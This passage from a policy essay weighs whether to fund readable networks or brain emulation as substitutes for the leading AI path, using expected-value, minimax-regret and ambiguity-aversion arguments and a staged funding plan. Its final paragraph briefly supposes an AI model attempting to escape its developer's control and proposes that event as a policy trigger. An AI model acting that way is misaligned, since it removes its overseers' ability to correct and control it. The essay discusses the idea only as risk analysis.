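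The real cost of a programme is therefore the best other use of the same money. One such use is safety research on the leading path. In Gan's scenario, raising safety research from 5 to about 15 per cent of a company's computing power lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 58 per cent over 18 months. Gan reports that Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. If that spending doubles every six months, the extra safety research would cost about $11 billion, so each $100 million would lower the risk by about 1,600 in a million. If the risk starts at 25 per cent, the reduction is about 800 in a million. That is 17 times the middle estimate for readable networks and 50 times the one for emulation, before subtracting spillover.

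This comparison is rough because the scenario assumes values for how dangerous AI is and how well safety research works, and because a charity's grant might replace money the company would have spent anyway. Still, safety research would have to be far less effective than the scenario assumes for the middle estimate for readable networks to overtake that for safety research.

That could happen if safety research works badly. Gan also considers a case in which it is only a quarter as productive as assumed. In the higher-risk version, extra safety research then lowers the risk only from 97.9 to 96.8 per cent, or about 110 in a million for each $100 million. People would almost certainly need a substitute, so *N* would be close to 1 and the middle estimate for readable networks would rise to about 160. In the lower-risk version, safety research still stays ahead. The case for a second path is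 therefore strongest for someone who expects the leading path to be very dangerous and expects little progress in making it safer.

Another alternative is to build government capacity. Winter and Bullock recommend requiring companies to report on their most advanced models, protecting employees who disclose dangers, and paying for better safety tests. These measures are cheap compared with a research programme. They say one abandoned American reporting rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. But recruiting experts and setting up secure ways to share information takes years, so governments cannot wait until an emergency to start.

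A capable government could make developers more likely to switch to a substitute. If $100 million raised *S* from 0.2 to 0.3, it would add 24 in a million to the middle estimate for readable networks. The government could also act directly on the leading path. If the same money added a 1 per cent chance of a one-year pause that lowered the risk from 25 to 10 per cent, the benefit would be 0.01 × 0.15, or 1,500 in a million. Even a 0.1 per cent chance would give a benefit of three times the middle estimate for readable networks.

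### Testing a plan against many assumptions

Robust decision making is a method for choosing plans when people cannot agree on the probabilities. Analysts test each plan against many sets of assumptions instead of calculating the best plan for one set. They look for the conditions that make each plan fail, then try to change the plan so that it fails less often.

The table above gives three values each for *T*, *S* and *R*, which makes 27 combinations for each programme. The next table shows how many pass the break-even test at three levels of spillover.

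| AI brought forward by | Emulation passes | Readable networks pass |
|---|---|---|
| No time | 23 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
| 0.1 days | 9 of 27 | 15 of 27 |
| 0.8 days | 3 of 27 | 6 of 27 |

Some combinations are much more plausible than others, so these counts are not probabilities, but they help identify what makes each programme fail. With 0.8 days of spillover, both programmes pass only with the highest value of *T*. For emulation, that value assumes a 50% chance of a pause and that early research saves three times as much time as the earlier estimate.

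The analyst would next look for a version of each programme with less spillover. For instance, funding brain maps without experiments on learning would reduce *H* but also *T*, so the maps may be worth more for ordinary safety research than as progress towards a substitute.

### Choosing the plan with the least regret

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing without probabilities. A plan's regret is how much worse the plan turns out than the best plan would have in the same circumstances. The funder works out the largest regret each plan could produce and chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

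In the two-stage example, a study costs 1, full development costs 20, and a working substitute is worth 500 if people need it. The table shows each plan's result, with its regret in brackets.

| Plan | Substitute viable and needed | Not viable or not needed | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 (479) | 0 (0) | 479 |
| Study first | 479 (0) | −1 (1) | 1 |
| Commit to full development | 479 (0) | −21 (21) | 21 |

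Studying first is clearly best by this rule, because a funder who skips the study might miss a gain of 479, and paying for it can waste only 1.

However, minimax regret ignores how likely each outcome is. A funder following it would pay for the study whether the chance of a substitute being both viable and needed was 6 per cent or one in a billion. By expected value, the study is worthwhile only if that chance is above 1 in 480, or about 0.2 per cent. The funder would therefore pay for the study even in the most pessimistic version of the example, where the chance was 0.06 per cent and the study lost 0.71 on average.

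The result also depends on which outcomes the funder thinks to include. Suppose the funder adds the possibility that spillover from the study causes a disaster with a loss of 500. The study's largest regret becomes 501, higher than the 479 for doing nothing, so the recommendation reverses. Again, it doesn't matter whether the chance of this disaster is one in ten or one in a billion.

Gan uses the rule in a more limited way. A regulator has to set how an AI company divides its computing power between customers, research on more capable models and safety research, before anyone knows how well safety research works. In some of the 13 possibilities Gan considers, safety research is unusually productive or unproductive. In others, it also makes AI more capable, or the danger continues after the most advanced AI is complete. For each possibility, a computer calculates the risk of catastrophe under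 11,804 ways of dividing the computing power. The regulator chooses the division whose risk stays close to the lowest affordable risk in all 13 possibilities.

In Gan's main case, the chosen division gives 14.5 per cent of the computing power to safety research. In the ten possibilities without spillover, the risk under the chosen division was always within 0.28 percentage points of the lowest the regulator could have achieved with full knowledge, whichever budget Gan used. Spillover raised the largest such gap, or regret, to 5.9 points in the main case. If safety research also makes AI more capable, moving computing power into it delays progress less, so a regulator who knew this could have moved more. Learning whether spillover existed would reduce the largest regret to zero, but learning whether safety research was unproductive would not reduce it.

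This gives funders of slower paths another reason to investigate spillover early, although in Gan's model spillover matters because it changes what the regulator can afford. The model also shows that a division can have low regret without being safe. If danger continues at full strength after the most advanced AI is complete, the chosen division leaves a 99 per cent risk of catastrophe, yet its regret is zero because no affordable division does better.

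Minimax regret can also divide a budget between projects. In the higher-risk version of Gan's scenario, $100 million spent on safety research lowers the risk by about 1,600 in a million if such research works as assumed, while the same money spent on readable networks lowers it by 120. If safety research is only a quarter as productive, the reductions are 110 for safety research and 160 for readable networks. A funder who spends everything on safety research therefore risks a regret of 50 in a million, while one who spends everything on readable networks risks 1,480. The largest possible regret is smallest when about 3 per cent of the money goes to readable networks as modest insurance. Dividing a budget is probably a more sensible use of the rule than deciding whether to fund a programme at all, because both levels of productivity are fairly plausible.

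### Disliking unknown odds

Many people prefer a gamble with known odds to one with unknown odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. In an example from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whether the prize is for drawing red or black. No single estimate of the second urn's mixture can explain both choices, because if red is less likely than in the first urn, black must be more likely.

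An ambiguity-averse funder might consider a range of probabilities and judge each plan by the least favourable one. In the two-stage example, the study's value ranges from −0.71 to 27.8, so this funder would refuse to pay for it because the lowest value is negative. A less extreme funder could also put some weight on the best case, and a weight of only 2.5 per cent would be enough to justify the study.

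This caution should apply to doing nothing as well as to the new programme, because relying on the leading path is also a gamble with unknown odds. For readable networks, using the lowest value of *T* reduces the middle estimate from 48 to about 10 in a million. Raising *N* to 0.75, the catastrophe risk in Gan's higher-risk version, increases it to 24 in a million. A funder who is cautious about both the leading path and the substitute should therefore be less pessimistic about the programme than one who doubts only the substitute.

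A cautious funder should also allow for the worst plausible spillover. At 24 in a million, a speed-up of about an hour and a half would be enough to make the programme harmful.

### A staged funding rule

A funder can avoid much of this difficulty by first spending a little money to investigate the unknown most likely to change the decision, which is usually spillover. Suppose a programme on readable networks would lower the risk by 48 in a million at a cost equivalent to 1 in a million, and spillover is equally likely to add nothing or 330 in a million to the risk. On average the programme would add 118 in a million to the combined cost and risk, so the funder should reject it. If a $5 million investigation could reveal whether there would be spillover, the funder would go ahead only if there was none. The average benefit would then be 0.5 × 47, or about 23 in a million, while the investigation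 would cost the equivalent of only 0.05 in a million.

With these numbers, the investigation would have to reach the right conclusion at least 86 per cent of the time, because funding a programme with heavy spillover does much more harm than rejecting a harmless one.

A funder with $100 million could commit itself to the following limits from January 2027.

| Stage | Maximum spending | Decision date | Condition for continuing |
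|---|---|---|---|
| First grants | $5 million | June 2027 | Outside reviewers expect the whole programme to bring advanced AI forward by less than a tenth of a day |
| Larger test | $25 million | December 2027 | A model trained with ten times as much computing power as Steerling-8B stays readable and needs less than twice the computing power of an equally capable ordinary model |
| Remaining programme | $70 million | Every six months | A government or company has agreed to pay for full development, and there is still time to complete it |

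The limit is a tenth of a day because, in the middle case, any larger speed-up would cancel the benefit. The first decision date is early because some forecasters expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. If a three-year grant is reviewed only at the end, the option could easily expire before the review.

Most of the money in this plan goes to readable networks because researchers can test them quickly. An emulation project could receive part of the first $5 million to make a pilot map of the hypothalamus or brainstem. Experiments on learning would have to wait for a pause.

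Targets should be relative to the leading path, because fixed numbers become outdated. California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that a few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Similarly, a readable network that matches the leading models of 2026 may be of little use as a substitute in 2028.

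The programme should have to remain competitive with other uses of the money, as well as meet the stopping criteria set out earlier. At each decision date, reviewers should compare the next grant with spending on safety research on the leading path and on government capacity, using the same estimates of *N* and *L* for all three. Unused money should go to the best of these alternatives, so that closing the programme does not mean losing the safety budget.

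The funder also needs a plan for beginning full development. Winter and Bullock recommend "if-then commitments", rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs. A government could agree in advance to pay for full development if independent evaluators no longer judged the risk from leading models to be low. Since METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, the agreement should include other triggers, such as a serious attempt by a model to escape its developer's control or the start of an international pause.
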